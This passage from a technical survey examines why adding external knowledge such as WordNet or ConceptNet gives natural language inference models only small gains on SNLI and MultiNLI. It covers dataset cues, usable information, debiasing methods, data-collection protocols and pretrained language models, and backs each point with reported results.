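| DAM | 94.6 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| Conditional encoder | 73.2 | 40.0 | 54.3 | 55.5 |

The results for opposites support the idea that models learn specific word pairs from training. DAM got 98% right when the training data had the two words in the same order, but only half when it didn't. Just 40 examples had an unseen order, but the difference was statistically significant for all three models.

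The results for general and specific words do not support it, because the models did no worse on an unseen order. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that the models had learned these relations from pretrained word vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, since the conditional encoder started from random vectors and its performance didn't drop either.

The models also learned something cruder than a dictionary relation. A girl who hugs her brother on a footbridge is on a bridge, but a bridge may not be a footbridge. When swapping such words changed the correct label, ESIM's accuracy was only 31.5%, because it usually kept its original answer. In another experiment, the researchers paired the premise "An elderly woman sitting on a bench" with the hypothesis "A young mother sits down", then changed "young" to "aged", which turned the contradiction into a neutral pair. When this type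 of edit changed the label, ESIM made 131 errors, and in 100 of them it repeated its earlier answer.

ESIM scored 88% on SNLI's ordinary development set, so these weaknesses rarely matter there. Knowing the usual label for two words in their usual order is normally enough. WordNet would help more on pairs that break this pattern, but SNLI apparently has few of them.

### Are SNLI's sentences too short?

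KIM looks up every combination of a premise word and a hypothesis word, so short sentences give it fewer chances to find a relation. An entailed pair has about 27 combinations in SNLI and about 72 in SciTail, based on Khot and colleagues' average word counts.

However, fewer combinations do not necessarily mean fewer facts. Kapanipathi and colleagues counted the ConceptNet links that their system, KES, collected for each pair. With the loosest filter, SNLI had 80 links per pair, MultiNLI had 76, and SciTail had 43. With the strictest filter, SNLI had the fewest, at 10, while SciTail had 12 and MultiNLI had 20. MultiNLI had twice as many links as SNLI under that filter, but KES did not help more on MultiNLI.

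The experiments with less training data are better evidence that short sentences aren't the main obstacle. KIM's gain from WordNet shrank from 10 points to 0.6 as the training set grew, but the SNLI test sentences and the relations that WordNet lists for them stayed the same. The sentences must therefore match plenty of useful facts, and the gain shrank because the model had already learned more from the training data.

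Breaking NLI points the same way. Its hypotheses are somewhat longer than SNLI's, but the wording is just as plain.

Short sentences may matter more for methods that retrieve facts by topic, because a short caption gives little context for choosing among ConceptNet's many links.

### How much information can a fact add?

We can describe these explanations more exactly using usable information, a measure of the information that a given type of model can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* because standard information theory does not account for how hard information is to extract. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader learns nothing from it.

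Let V be a family of models, such as all the versions of BERT that training could produce. The uncertainty about a label Y, given an input X, is the lowest average loss that any model in V can achieve:

H(Y | X) = min over models f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

Here f(Y | X) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The usable information in X is the amount by which it reduces this uncertainty, compared with giving the model a blank input:

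I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

With three equally common labels, the initial uncertainty about an example's label is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so no input can provide more information about the label than that.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single examples and applied it to SNLI. They trained BERT on complete pairs and on altered versions, such as pairs with their words shuffled. The first three columns of numbers are their results in bits, and the last is the simple average.

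| Input | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pair | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 | 1.19 |
| Pair with words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 | 1.11 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 | 0.57 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 | 0.00 |
| Only the words that occur in both | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 | 0.30 |

The hypothesis alone provides almost half of the usable information in the full premise-hypothesis pair. Shuffling the words removes only about 6% of the pair's usable information, so BERT can usually predict the label from the words present, regardless of their order. This should favor a resource like WordNet, which records relations between words, but it also makes word cues and memorized word pairs more effective.

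The measure has a conditional form, which *Conditional probing* (2021) introduced to find out what one input adds to another. For a premise P, a hypothesis H and a set of external facts K, the information that the facts add is

I(K → Y | P, H) = H(Y | P, H) − H(Y | P, H, K)

To estimate it, researchers would train one model on the pairs with their facts and another on the pairs with a blank in place of the facts, then compare the average losses. Measuring the facts alone would not work, because facts that are useless alone could still help alongside the sentences. In the table, for example, the premise provides no information alone, but adding it to the hypothesis raises the total from 0.57 to 1.19 bits.

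Cues and repeated word pairs reduce the formula's first term, because the model can predict the label fairly confidently without any facts. Short sentences would make K less informative, so the second term would be nearly as large as the first. Gradient starvation would instead affect the estimate through training. The definition assumes the best model in V, but starvation could keep training from finding it. The estimate would then be too low even if the facts contained the information.

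The table also shows the most that facts could add for BERT. Given the complete pair, 1.58 − 1.19 = 0.39 bits of uncertainty remain, so facts can remove at most that much. BERT already has a lot of knowledge from pretraining, and the limit would be higher for a weaker model such as ESIM. It would also be higher on MultiNLI, where Ethayarajh and colleagues found less usable information than on SNLI.

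For a single pair, a fact that raises the probability of the correct label from p to q adds log₂(q/p) bits. If a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.2 in the wheat and corn example, and WordNet raises it to 0.8, the fact adds two bits. If a cue has already brought the probability to 0.95, a fact can add at most 0.07 bits. In the made-up example with 3% unseen word pairs, two bits for each of those pairs would average 0.06 bits over the whole test set.

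Measuring bits would also reveal improvements that accuracy misses. A fact that raises the probability of the correct label from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.58 bits but doesn't change the answer. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for too long, the models gave the correct labels much lower probability, but their accuracy fell only slightly. Researchers have since used the conditional measure to test datasets, as in *Data Checklist* (2024). But the studies of external knowledge in NLI report accuracy, so we don't know how many bits their facts added.

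### Large training sets and word vectors

The amount of training data could explain the small gain without cues or narrow wording. A model may learn most of what it needs from half a million labeled pairs, even if their wording is varied. The gains from external knowledge are much larger with less training data, which supports this explanation.

Dataset size could also explain the small gain, but its effect is hard to separate from that of repeated word pairs, because a larger dataset repeats more of them. Gains are also small on MultiNLI, which is almost as large as SNLI but more varied. This suggests that size matters more than narrow wording. But a model doesn't learn every relation from a large dataset alone. After training on all of SNLI, ESIM got only 25% of the country pairs in Breaking NLI right.

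Pretrained word vectors may also already contain the knowledge. Weissenborn and colleagues found that ConceptNet helped somewhat more when they reduced both the training data and the size of the word vectors. They report that reducing either one alone had a similar but weaker effect, but they don't give the figures. The training data and the word vectors may therefore each supply some of what ConceptNet contains, but we can't tell how much.

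An experiment by Li and Sethy counts against word vectors as the main explanation. They also trained a small Transformer with random initial word vectors, so it had no information about words before training on SNLI. If pretrained vectors made WordNet redundant, this model should have gained a lot from it.

| Layers with WordNet relations | SNLI (%) | Breaking NLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 40.9 |
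| First only | 82.5 | 55.4 |
| Second only | 82.2 | 54.8 |
| Third only | 81.7 | 53.9 |
| All three | 82.4 | 57.6 |

WordNet added at most one point on SNLI but 13 to 17 points on Breaking NLI, the same pattern as with pretrained vectors. The model must have learned most of what it needed for SNLI from SNLI's training pairs.

Pretrained word vectors still have some effect, since Bahdanau and colleagues' dictionary definitions added 1.6 points on SNLI to a model without them. But that gain is also small, so external knowledge is not very valuable on SNLI even when the model lacks pretrained vectors.

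### Missing facts, irrelevant facts and weak fusion

Flaws in the knowledge, or in the way a model uses it, could also keep the gain small. Besides alignment errors like the one with "North Korean", Li and colleagues found Breaking NLI pairs that KIM got wrong because WordNet lacked the relation. In one pair, "sun-lit" became "moon-lit", and WordNet doesn't link those words.

Li and colleagues also compared the models on MultiNLI-based pairs that test opposites. ESIM got 32.0% right, KIM 49.1% and BERT 56.1%. At least one of BERT and KIM was right on 65.2% of the pairs, and they concluded that WordNet and pretraining complement each other. But much of the increase over BERT alone comes from having a second model. At least one of BERT and ESIM was right on 61.6%, although ESIM has no WordNet relations, so KIM added only 3.6 points more than ESIM did. KIM's 17-point lead over ESIM is the clearer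 result. This is a second test on which WordNet helps a lot, and Glockner and colleagues did not design it.

Irrelevant facts are more of a problem with ConceptNet. Kapanipathi and colleagues tried four filter settings for each text model and kept the best. On SNLI, three of the four models did best with the second-strictest filter, which leaves fewer than five added concepts per pair, versus about 20 with the loosest. Those three models seem to have done better without most of what KES could retrieve. On SciTail, though, two of the four did best with the loosest filter.

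A model can also receive a useful fact in a form it can't use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an input can contain a lot of information about a label but encode it in such a complicated way that little of it is usable. Combining facts with text poorly (weak fusion) would have the same effect.

HBMP was the text model that gained least from KES on Breaking NLI. Kapanipathi and colleagues suspect this is because its final classifier receives about 14,000 numbers from the text and only 900 from the graph, which may lead it to rely on the text.

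These problems probably reduce every system's accuracy somewhat, but the large gains on Breaking NLI show that both KIM and the Transformer from Li and Sethy can use WordNet's relations. The gains are weaker evidence about systems that use ConceptNet, because Breaking NLI tests simple relations between words, which are easier to retrieve and use than most everyday facts.

The gains on SNLI are also small compared with differences between versions of the same model. Weissenborn and colleagues carefully tuned their own version of ESIM, which scored 0.8 points below the published result on SNLI but about five points above the published result on MultiNLI. They suggested that the leading models had become too closely fitted to SNLI. If years of tuning had brought ESIM near the best score that a network of its type could reach on SNLI, any addition would have been unlikely to improve it much.

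### Do people agree on the labels?

External knowledge can't help much if the remaining errors are on pairs that people disagree about. Glockner and colleagues report an estimated human accuracy of 87.7% on SNLI. ESIM scored 88.0% before Chen and colleagues added WordNet, so there may have been little left to gain.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found some support for this. Annotators agreed least on the pairs from which BERT could extract the least information, and some of the hardest pairs had the wrong label, which knowledge about the world cannot help a model predict.

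Models can score above the human estimate of 87.7%, though. Li and Sethy's BERT scored 90.5% on SNLI without WordNet, and RoBERTa later reached 91.7%, so KIM's accuracy could have been at least three points higher. Li and Sethy's small Transformer scored about 82%, well below the human estimate, and it also gained no more than a point from WordNet. On MultiNLI, KIM reached only about 77%, while DeBERTa-large later scored 91.3%, so disagreement can't have limited KIM's gain there to about half a point.

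Some of the models' advantage over people may come from cues. SNLI's gold label matches the label the writer intended 91% of the time, and the wording of a hypothesis often reveals the intended label. For example, if a caption mentions a man and the hypothesis is "A tall human is outside," annotators might disagree about whether this is neutral or an entailment. But a model that has learned how SNLI's workers used "tall human" will answer "neutral" and usually be right, and a fact about men or height would not help it choose.

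If so, external knowledge should help least on pairs whose labels annotators disagree about. SNLI includes individual annotators' votes, so researchers could test this by comparing the gain on unanimous pairs with the gain on the rest.

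## Can the cues be removed, and does knowledge then add more?

If cues keep the gain from external knowledge small, the gain should grow once a model can no longer rely on them. Debiasing methods try to reduce this reliance by changing either the training objective or the training data. Several succeed, but they usually lower accuracy on ordinary test pairs. Researchers have almost always tested these methods without external knowledge, so we know much more about removing cues than about what knowledge adds afterwards.

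### Training against a cue-only model

A common method, the product of experts, trains two models in turn. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested it on NLI and on several question-answering tasks. The first model learns to predict the label from the cues alone, for instance by reading only the hypothesis. The main model then trains on both sentences, but its loss depends on the two models' combined prediction:

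p̂(label) = p(label) × b(label) / Σₖ p(k) × b(k)

Here b is the cue-only model's probability for a label and p is the main model's. Dividing by the sum over all labels k makes the results add up to 1. Training changes only the main model, which is then tested without the cue-only model.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping" and the cue-only model gives contradiction a probability of 90%. The table shows the combined prediction at two points in the main model's training.

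| Prediction | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-only model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main model, untrained | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Combined | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main model, partly trained | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Combined | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

As before, the push toward the correct label is 1 minus its probability. If this pair is a contradiction, the push on the untrained main model is only 0.10, compared with 0.67 if it were trained alone. If the premise is instead "Everyone in the room is awake", the correct label is entailment and the push is 0.95. The push is still 0.86 when the main model already gives entailment the highest probability. The main model therefore learns most from pairs in which the cues are missing or misleading.

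Bayes' rule justifies the multiplication if the cues and the rest of the pair are independent once we know the label:

p(label | pair) ∝ p(label | rest) × p(label | cues) / p(label)

When the three labels are equally common, the last term makes no difference. The cue-only model supplies the second term, so the main model learns the first.

Clark and colleagues checked this with an artificial cue. They added a digit to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis. The digit matched the label 80% of the time in training and was random in testing. Accuracy was 69.4% with ordinary training and 76.3% with the product of experts. A model trained on random digits, which had no cue to learn, scored 78.9%, so the product of experts recovered almost three quarters of the accuracy lost to the cue.

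Training the main model alongside a cue-only model worked less well when a second mark in the hypothesis showed whether the digit was reliable. The main model learned to predict against the label indicated by an unreliable digit, to cancel out the cue-only model, and it kept doing so at test time. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the cue-only model on each pair raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%. Real cues also vary in reliability, so the same problem could arise in SNLI.

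To test a natural cue, Clark and colleagues used HANS, a test set in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, whether or not the premise entails it. Their cue-only model predicted the label from word overlap. Training BERT with the product of experts raised its accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% and lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method, which gave less weight to training pairs that the cue-only model got right, reached 69.2% on HANS. Scores varied a lot between runs, so it is uncertain which method works better on HANS.

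Researchers do not need to know the cues in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trains a weak model in the ordinary way, so that it learns the easiest patterns, and then uses it as the cue-only model. One risk is that a weak model may also learn true and useful relations, such as that a dog is an animal, and the main model would then get less training signal for learning them.

Clark and colleagues point out another drawback. The main model learns little from pairs that the cues already explain, so the method in effect shrinks the training set. External knowledge helps more when there is less training data, so if a debiased model gained more from WordNet, the smaller effective training set could be the reason.

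### Two recent attempts on SNLI

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained ELECTRA-small on all of SNLI. Debiasing lowered the model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.00% but reduced its accuracy only slightly, from 89.3% to 89.1%.

The method gives each training pair a weight of about 1/c^1.5, where c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its preferred label, rather than multiplying probabilities as the title suggests. The weight is the same regardless of whether that label is correct. A pair with the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping" therefore gets less weight even when it is an entailment, although such pairs would teach a model not to rely on "nobody". A true product of experts gives them more influence.

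The fall in agreement is also hard to interpret because Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in others. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as that model is right. If 45.8% is correct, debiasing brought agreement close to the ideal level, but if 57.7% is correct, agreement was already too low and debiasing lowered it further.

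In the December 2025 work that balanced "nobody is" between two labels, Román Jaimes changed the data instead. The method selects SNLI pairs that contain one of the strongest two-word cues and has the language model GPT-5 mini edit the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the label changes. For example, "The boys are outside" became a contradiction when the edited premise put the boys' trampoline indoors. Two language models had to approve each new pair.

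This produced 14,631 new training pairs. Fine-tuning ELECTRA-small only on these and their originals lowered its accuracy on SNLI's development set from 89.4% to 84.1%. When an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, newly sampled for each pass through the data, was mixed in, accuracy was 88.4%. On a test set of 468 originals and their edited versions, the model got both versions right in 81.0% of cases, up from 63.5%.

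A model that ignores the premise can't get both right, so the gain is evidence that the model used the premise more. But the gain may overstate how well the model would do elsewhere, because the same process produced the training and test pairs. The edited pairs are all entailments or contradictions, so a model that can recognize a machine-edited premise has a new cue for ruling out neutral. The phrase "Nobody is" also still rules out neutral.

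### Filtering the training data

Deleting pairs that contain cues is simpler than rewriting them. Liu and colleagues listed phrases that occur with one label more often than a chosen threshold, then removed every training pair whose hypothesis contained one. They compared each filtered set with a random subset of the same size and label balance. These results are for ESIM on SNLI. "Hard" is their strict set of 327 pairs with misleading phrases, and "Easy" is the counterpart with helpful phrases.

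| Training pairs kept | Selection | All test pairs (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Everything | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| 67.4% | Threshold of 80% | 86.2 | 92.1 | 70.9 |
| 67.4% | Random | 86.9 | 97.3 | 67.9 |
| 43.8% | Threshold of 70% | 83.8 | 88.2 | 68.8 |
| 43.8% | Random | 85.9 | 97.2 | 64.2 |
| 19.8% | Threshold of 60% | 78.6 | 79.4 | 63.6 |
| 19.8% | Random | 83.6 | 96.6 | 62.2 |
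| 4.0% | Threshold of 50% | 65.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| 4.0% | Random | 76.8 | 94.6 | 48.9 |

Filtering beat random deletion on Hard pairs at every size, by between 1.4 and 4.9 points. But with less than half of the data left, the gain from removing cues roughly offset the loss from having fewer examples. The best filtered model gained only 2.7 points on Hard pairs over ordinary training, or about nine pairs, and still got 29% of them wrong. Cues in the training data can't be the only reason these pairs are hard.

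A stricter filter can reverse a cue instead of removing it. Suppose a hypothesis-only classifier always predicts "contradiction" for hypotheses containing "sleeping", and a filter deletes every pair the classifier labels correctly. The remaining pairs with "sleeping" are all entailment or neutral, so the word now rules out contradiction. A filter can avoid this by keeping equal numbers of each label for "sleeping", but the deletions then change the label balance of every other word in those sentences.

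### New instructions for workers

Preventing cues during collection would avoid these problems. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues had 19 professional annotators write hypotheses for Wikipedia text under five sets of instructions, one of them close to MultiNLI's. Each set produced 8,500 training pairs.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on each set and measured its accuracy with and without the premise. They also tested whether the data was useful for transfer by training the model on NLI first and then on another task. The last column gives the average score on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. Without any NLI training, RoBERTa's average was 67.3.

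| What annotators did | Hypothesis only (%) | Both sentences (%) | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote three sentences, as for MultiNLI | 57.9 | 84.8 | 72.2 |
| Did the same for a whole paragraph | 48.3 | 78.3 | 70.3 |
| Edited three copies of the premise | 40.4 | 82.9 | 69.6 |
| Edited a sentence similar to the premise | 45.1 | 82.5 | 70.3 |
| Wrote sentences that fit the premise but not a similar one | 56.9 | 91.6 | 69.2 |

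The last method used only two labels, so its accuracies are not comparable with the others. Having annotators edit copies of the premise reduced the cues most. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell by 17.5 points, while accuracy with both sentences fell by only 1.9. The link between negation and contradiction mostly disappeared, probably because annotators could change a detail in the copied sentence and didn't need a stock phrase.

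Yet data from all four new methods transferred worse than data from the MultiNLI method, including with a second network, XLNet. Bowman and colleagues concluded that cues are a tolerable side effect of the creativity that open-ended instructions encourage. Their results count against using the new methods for training data, but not against using them for test sets, which a fair measurement of external knowledge requires.

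In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) built sentence pairs without having crowdworkers write anything. One method paired similar sentences from news articles or Wikipedia. Another paired English Wikipedia sentences with machine translations of matching sentences in other languages. Workers only chose labels, so the same budget bought about twice as many pairs.

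The new pairs had weaker links between single words and labels, but word overlap was a much stronger cue to the label. In the automatically paired news data, the two sentences shared 47% of their distinct words in entailments and 22% in contradictions, compared with 24% and 18% when workers wrote the hypotheses. Preparing RoBERTa for five other tasks by training it on the automatic pairs lowered its average score by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while training it on the crowd-written pairs changed the score by half a point or less. Vania and colleagues concluded that crowd writing was still the best method available.

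In a third trial, reported in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021), linguists supervised the writing. After each of five weekly rounds, they used PMI to find the words most tied to each label and banned workers from using them with that label. They also offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as using none of the premise's main words or relying on background knowledge. In one pair that relied on background knowledge, the premise mentions Britain and America and the hypothesis refers to countries on opposite sides of the world.

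Hypothesis-only accuracy was lower than in a control group, and the difference grew over the five rounds, but accuracy stayed above chance. The resulting test pairs were about five points harder for RoBERTa but had no more labeling errors. Training on the new data again didn't raise accuracy on other NLI datasets. Expert time made each example 31% more expensive, and a chat channel between workers and linguists added to the cost without measurable benefit.

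### Writing against a model, or with one

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) keeps MultiNLI's basic task but rewards workers for writing pairs that a trained model gets wrong. This should discourage obvious cues, since the model has already learned them. But when Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI's full training set, which also includes SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 53.2% on ANLI's validation set when given only the hypothesis. It scored 61.5% when given both sentences, only about eight points more.

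The second score is low partly because workers had chosen pairs that fool RoBERTa, but the first is still far above chance. With a sample of 8,500 training pairs, hypothesis-only accuracy was 34.3%. This is weak evidence that ANLI has no cues, because RoBERTa scored only 35.7% with that sample even when given both sentences, so it had learned almost nothing useful for ANLI. Cues can go undetected when the training sample is small, and the same caution applies to the low score for edited premises.

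The language model GPT-3 drafted the pairs in WANLI, a dataset from 2022, modeling them on difficult MultiNLI examples, and crowd workers revised and labeled them. Models nearly always detected a swapped premise on WANLI, but the swap test doesn't rule out subtler cues.

Proebsting and Poliak found that, without human revision, language models leave stronger cues than crowd workers do. Checking the labels doesn't reveal these cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, the researchers agreed with 94.3% of the labels in a sample of 300 GPT-4 pairs, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI.

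Using several language models to write the hypotheses might not help much either, because their cues overlap. A classifier trained only on Llama 2's hypotheses correctly labeled 70% of Mistral's and 81% of GPT-4's.

### Should every word be balanced?

All of these methods assume we can tell a bad correlation from a good one. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" is more common in positive movie reviews, but a competent reader knows it can be sarcastic or negated. A classifier that relies on the word alone has learned how people write reviews without learning to understand them. For NLI, this standard would require each word to occur equally often with all three labels.

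They also explain why ordinary data collection can't meet the standard. Suppose people draw examples from an unbiased source with two labels, but reject an example with probability r when a word appears with the label they don't expect. The word's share of the expected label is then

1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2, the share is 56% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 56% and strengthens the evidence that the imbalance is real.

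To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the share of a word's n uses that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, one third for SNLI. After a correction for testing 28,000 words, the imbalance is significant when z is above about 5. In SNLI, 93% of the 134 uses of "no" are in contradictions, which gives a z of about 15. Only 36% of the 56,721 uses of the phrase "man is" are in contradictions, but its z is still about 13 because the phrase is so common. A strong, rare cue and a very weak, common one can therefore have similar z values.

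Weak cues can still influence a model. Gardner and colleagues fed single words, with no other text, to a network trained on SNLI and compared words with high and low z values. High-z words, such as "for", "to" and "near", raised the predicted probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 points on average.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) disputes balancing as a remedy, arguing that too little is bound to leave spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal.

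If single words were balanced across labels, knowing that wheat and corn are different cereals would still help predict the label. "Corn" could occur equally often with each label while "wheat" opposite "corn" still indicated a contradiction. But cues that depend on two words, such as Feng and colleagues' code words, would also remain. Removing them would require balancing combinations of words as well. "Wheat" opposite "corn" would then be an entailment as often as a contradiction, and knowing the difference between the cereals would no longer help.

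Single-word balance is a sensible goal for a test set that measures what knowledge adds, because it weakens the simplest shortcuts without erasing relations between words. For training data, however, Bowman and colleagues found no sign in their trial that fewer cues help, although their methods also changed things other than the cues.

### Adding knowledge after debiasing

No published study seems to have measured the gain from external knowledge before and after debiasing. Nguyen came close by adding altered copies of SNLI's hypotheses to the training data, hoping to balance the vocabulary. Replacing words with WordNet synonyms raised ELECTRA-small's accuracy from 88.32% to 88.84% and lowered hypothesis-only accuracy from 69.37% to 69.24%.

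Neither change shows that WordNet's knowledge became more useful. The cues were almost as strong as before, and replacing random letters, which adds no knowledge, raised accuracy to 88.74%. WordNet's advantage over these typing errors was 0.1 points, or about ten test pairs.

The missing experiment could use existing models and data. Researchers would train ESIM and KIM on filtered SNLI and on a random subset of the same size. They would then compare the knowledge gains on Hard pairs:

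effect of removing cues = (KIM − ESIM, filtered) − (KIM − ESIM, random)

If WordNet added 4 points after filtering and 1.5 after random deletion, removing the cues would have raised the gain by 2.5 points. Random deletion controls for the smaller amount of training data. Each model would also need several training runs, since differences between versions of ESIM can be larger than this effect.

Filtering removes useful word pairs along with cues. An 80% threshold, for example, would delete every hypothesis that contains "a cat", including many from which a model could learn that a dog is not a cat. WordNet could then supply the missing relation, and KIM's advantage would grow even if cues had never kept it from using facts. To separate the two effects, researchers could count how often the words that determine each test pair's label still occur together in the training data, and compare gains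 only between test pairs with similar counts.

The background-knowledge pairs that Parrish and colleagues collected would make a useful second test. Workers wrote them to depend on facts the premise leaves out, and could not use the most obvious cue words. Unlike Breaking NLI, the pairs go beyond simple relations between two words. Parrish and colleagues did not use them to test a model with external knowledge.

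## What changes when a language model already holds the knowledge?

Adding WordNet's relations raised BERT's accuracy on Breaking NLI by only three points, compared with about 18 for ESIM. BERT had probably already learned most of those relations during pretraining, when it learned to predict hidden words in a large amount of text.

The loss is again −log p, where p is now the probability of the hidden word. Suppose the hidden word is "cereals" in "wheat, corn and other cereals". To predict it, the network has to connect both crops to the same general term, a fact KIM takes from WordNet. A sentence such as "The farmer switched from wheat to corn" is evidence that the two crops are different. ESIM's word vectors also come from ordinary text, but each word starts with the same vector in every sentence. A pretrained network computes a word's representation from the whole sentence, which gives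 it more ways to store and use a relation between words.

An external knowledge source can still help if a fact is too rare for the model to have learned, newer than its training text, or so obvious that people seldom write it down. The model may also have learned a fact but fail to apply it, in which case supplying the fact again might be enough.

### BERT's mistakes on MultiNLI

In *ERNIE-NLI*, Bauer, Deng and Bansal (2021) examined 40 errors per genre from a BERT model that labeled 83.9% of MultiNLI's development pairs correctly. They judged that at least half of these errors required outside knowledge. Their example pairs a premise about people cutting their expenses "for the Golden years" with a hypothesis about people decreasing them "for retirement". ConceptNet and the paraphrase collection PPDB together covered at least 70% of the concepts that the errors required.

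BERT got 16.1% of the pairs wrong, so by these figures, errors that need knowledge would account for about eight points of accuracy. If the two sources had corrected 70% of those errors, accuracy would have risen by more than five points.

The actual gain was much smaller. Bauer and colleagues labeled each relation in their sources as positive or negative for entailment. "Synonym" and even "related to" were positive, while "antonym" was negative. They trained BERT to predict the label for two concepts, then fed the resulting vectors into ERNIE, a version of BERT with an extra input for knowledge. Their best system scored 84.18%, compared with 83.42% for ordinary ERNIE and 83.90% for plain BERT. The gain over plain BERT was only 0.3 points, from a single training run.

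Even that gain may not come from the facts. Ordinary ERNIE and the new system gave different answers on 873 pairs, and 360 of those pairs contained no relation from the knowledge sources. When the new system switched to "entailment", it was right 63% of the time on pairs with a positive relation and 64% of the time on pairs without one. The positive relations also seem to have made the system answer "entailment" more often overall. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points on entailments but fell by 0.6 on contradictions.

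The error analysis is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Bauer and colleagues did not report how many of BERT's correct answers required outside knowledge. If the proportion was similar to that among its errors, missing knowledge may not have caused the errors. More pretraining and a bigger network helped far more than the added facts. The largest version of Google's T5 scored 92.2% on MultiNLI's test set without a knowledge graph.

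### Do people notice the difference?

A system might use knowledge in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, for example by giving better reasons for its answers. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* using e-SNLI, which adds human-written explanations of the labels to SNLI. Their base model combined ESIM's encoder, using BERT's vectors instead of ordinary word vectors, with a component that writes an explanation.

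They added knowledge in two ways. One used COMET, a language model trained to complete ConceptNet's triples, to generate related phrases. The other used vectors computed from ConceptNet to help align words. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to do the whole task. BLEU measures how many word sequences a generated explanation shares with a human one. The last three columns show accuracy on "stress tests", each designed to expose one weakness.

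| System | e-SNLI accuracy (%) | BLEU | Antonyms (%) | Numbers (%) | Negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with BERT vectors | 89.2 | 19.7 | 37.9 | 32.2 | 52.0 |
| With COMET | 89.0 | 18.8 | 34.5 | 35.5 | 52.9 |
| With ConceptNet alignment | 89.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 40.3 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | 89.7 | 26.9 | 54.8 | 28.8 | 42.8 |

Neither addition raised accuracy on e-SNLI when the model already used BERT's vectors. GPT-2 did much better on antonyms, the kind of relation a dictionary lists, but worse on numbers and negation. More knowledge about words evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can compare quantities or handle "not".

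Schuff and colleagues then asked crowd workers to rate seven systems and the original human answers on 100 pairs, half of which needed a lot of outside knowledge. Ratings of the labels did not differ significantly between systems, and ratings of the explanations differed significantly in only two comparisons. A system based on T5 had a BLEU score of 29.0, over nine points above the base model's, but its explanations did not get significantly better ratings. The human answers ranked in the lower half on every question.

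The result for labels is weak evidence because the largest difference in accuracy was about three points, or three pairs in a sample of 100. The result for explanations is stronger evidence. Schuff and colleagues suggest that e-SNLI's human answers may be too noisy to distinguish between good systems. If so, users are unlikely to notice a gain of a few tenths of a point from ConceptNet.

### Belief in the hypothesis as a cue

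Pretraining can also make it harder to tell whether a model uses the premise. If a model has learned that a hypothesis is true, it may answer "entailment" regardless of the premise, in which case its knowledge works as a hypothesis-only cue.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured this with LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on Levy/Holt, a dataset of short statements about two named people, places or things. For example, one premise is "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", and its hypothesis is "George Bush is a politician from Texas."

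They first showed each model only the hypothesis and asked if it was true, false or unknown. An answer of "true" counts here as belief. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one and kept the names, which in this case gave "George Bush resided in Texas". The new premise doesn't entail the hypothesis, so "entailment" is now a wrong answer. Finally, they compared how often each model made that mistake:

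ratio = P("entailment" | the model believes the hypothesis) / P("entailment" | it doesn't)

If a model's beliefs had no effect on its answers, the ratio would be about 1. It was 1.9 for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, but this could explain the doubling only if such pairs were much more common among believed hypotheses than among the others. The effect probably comes from pretraining, since LLaMA and PaLM had no other training.

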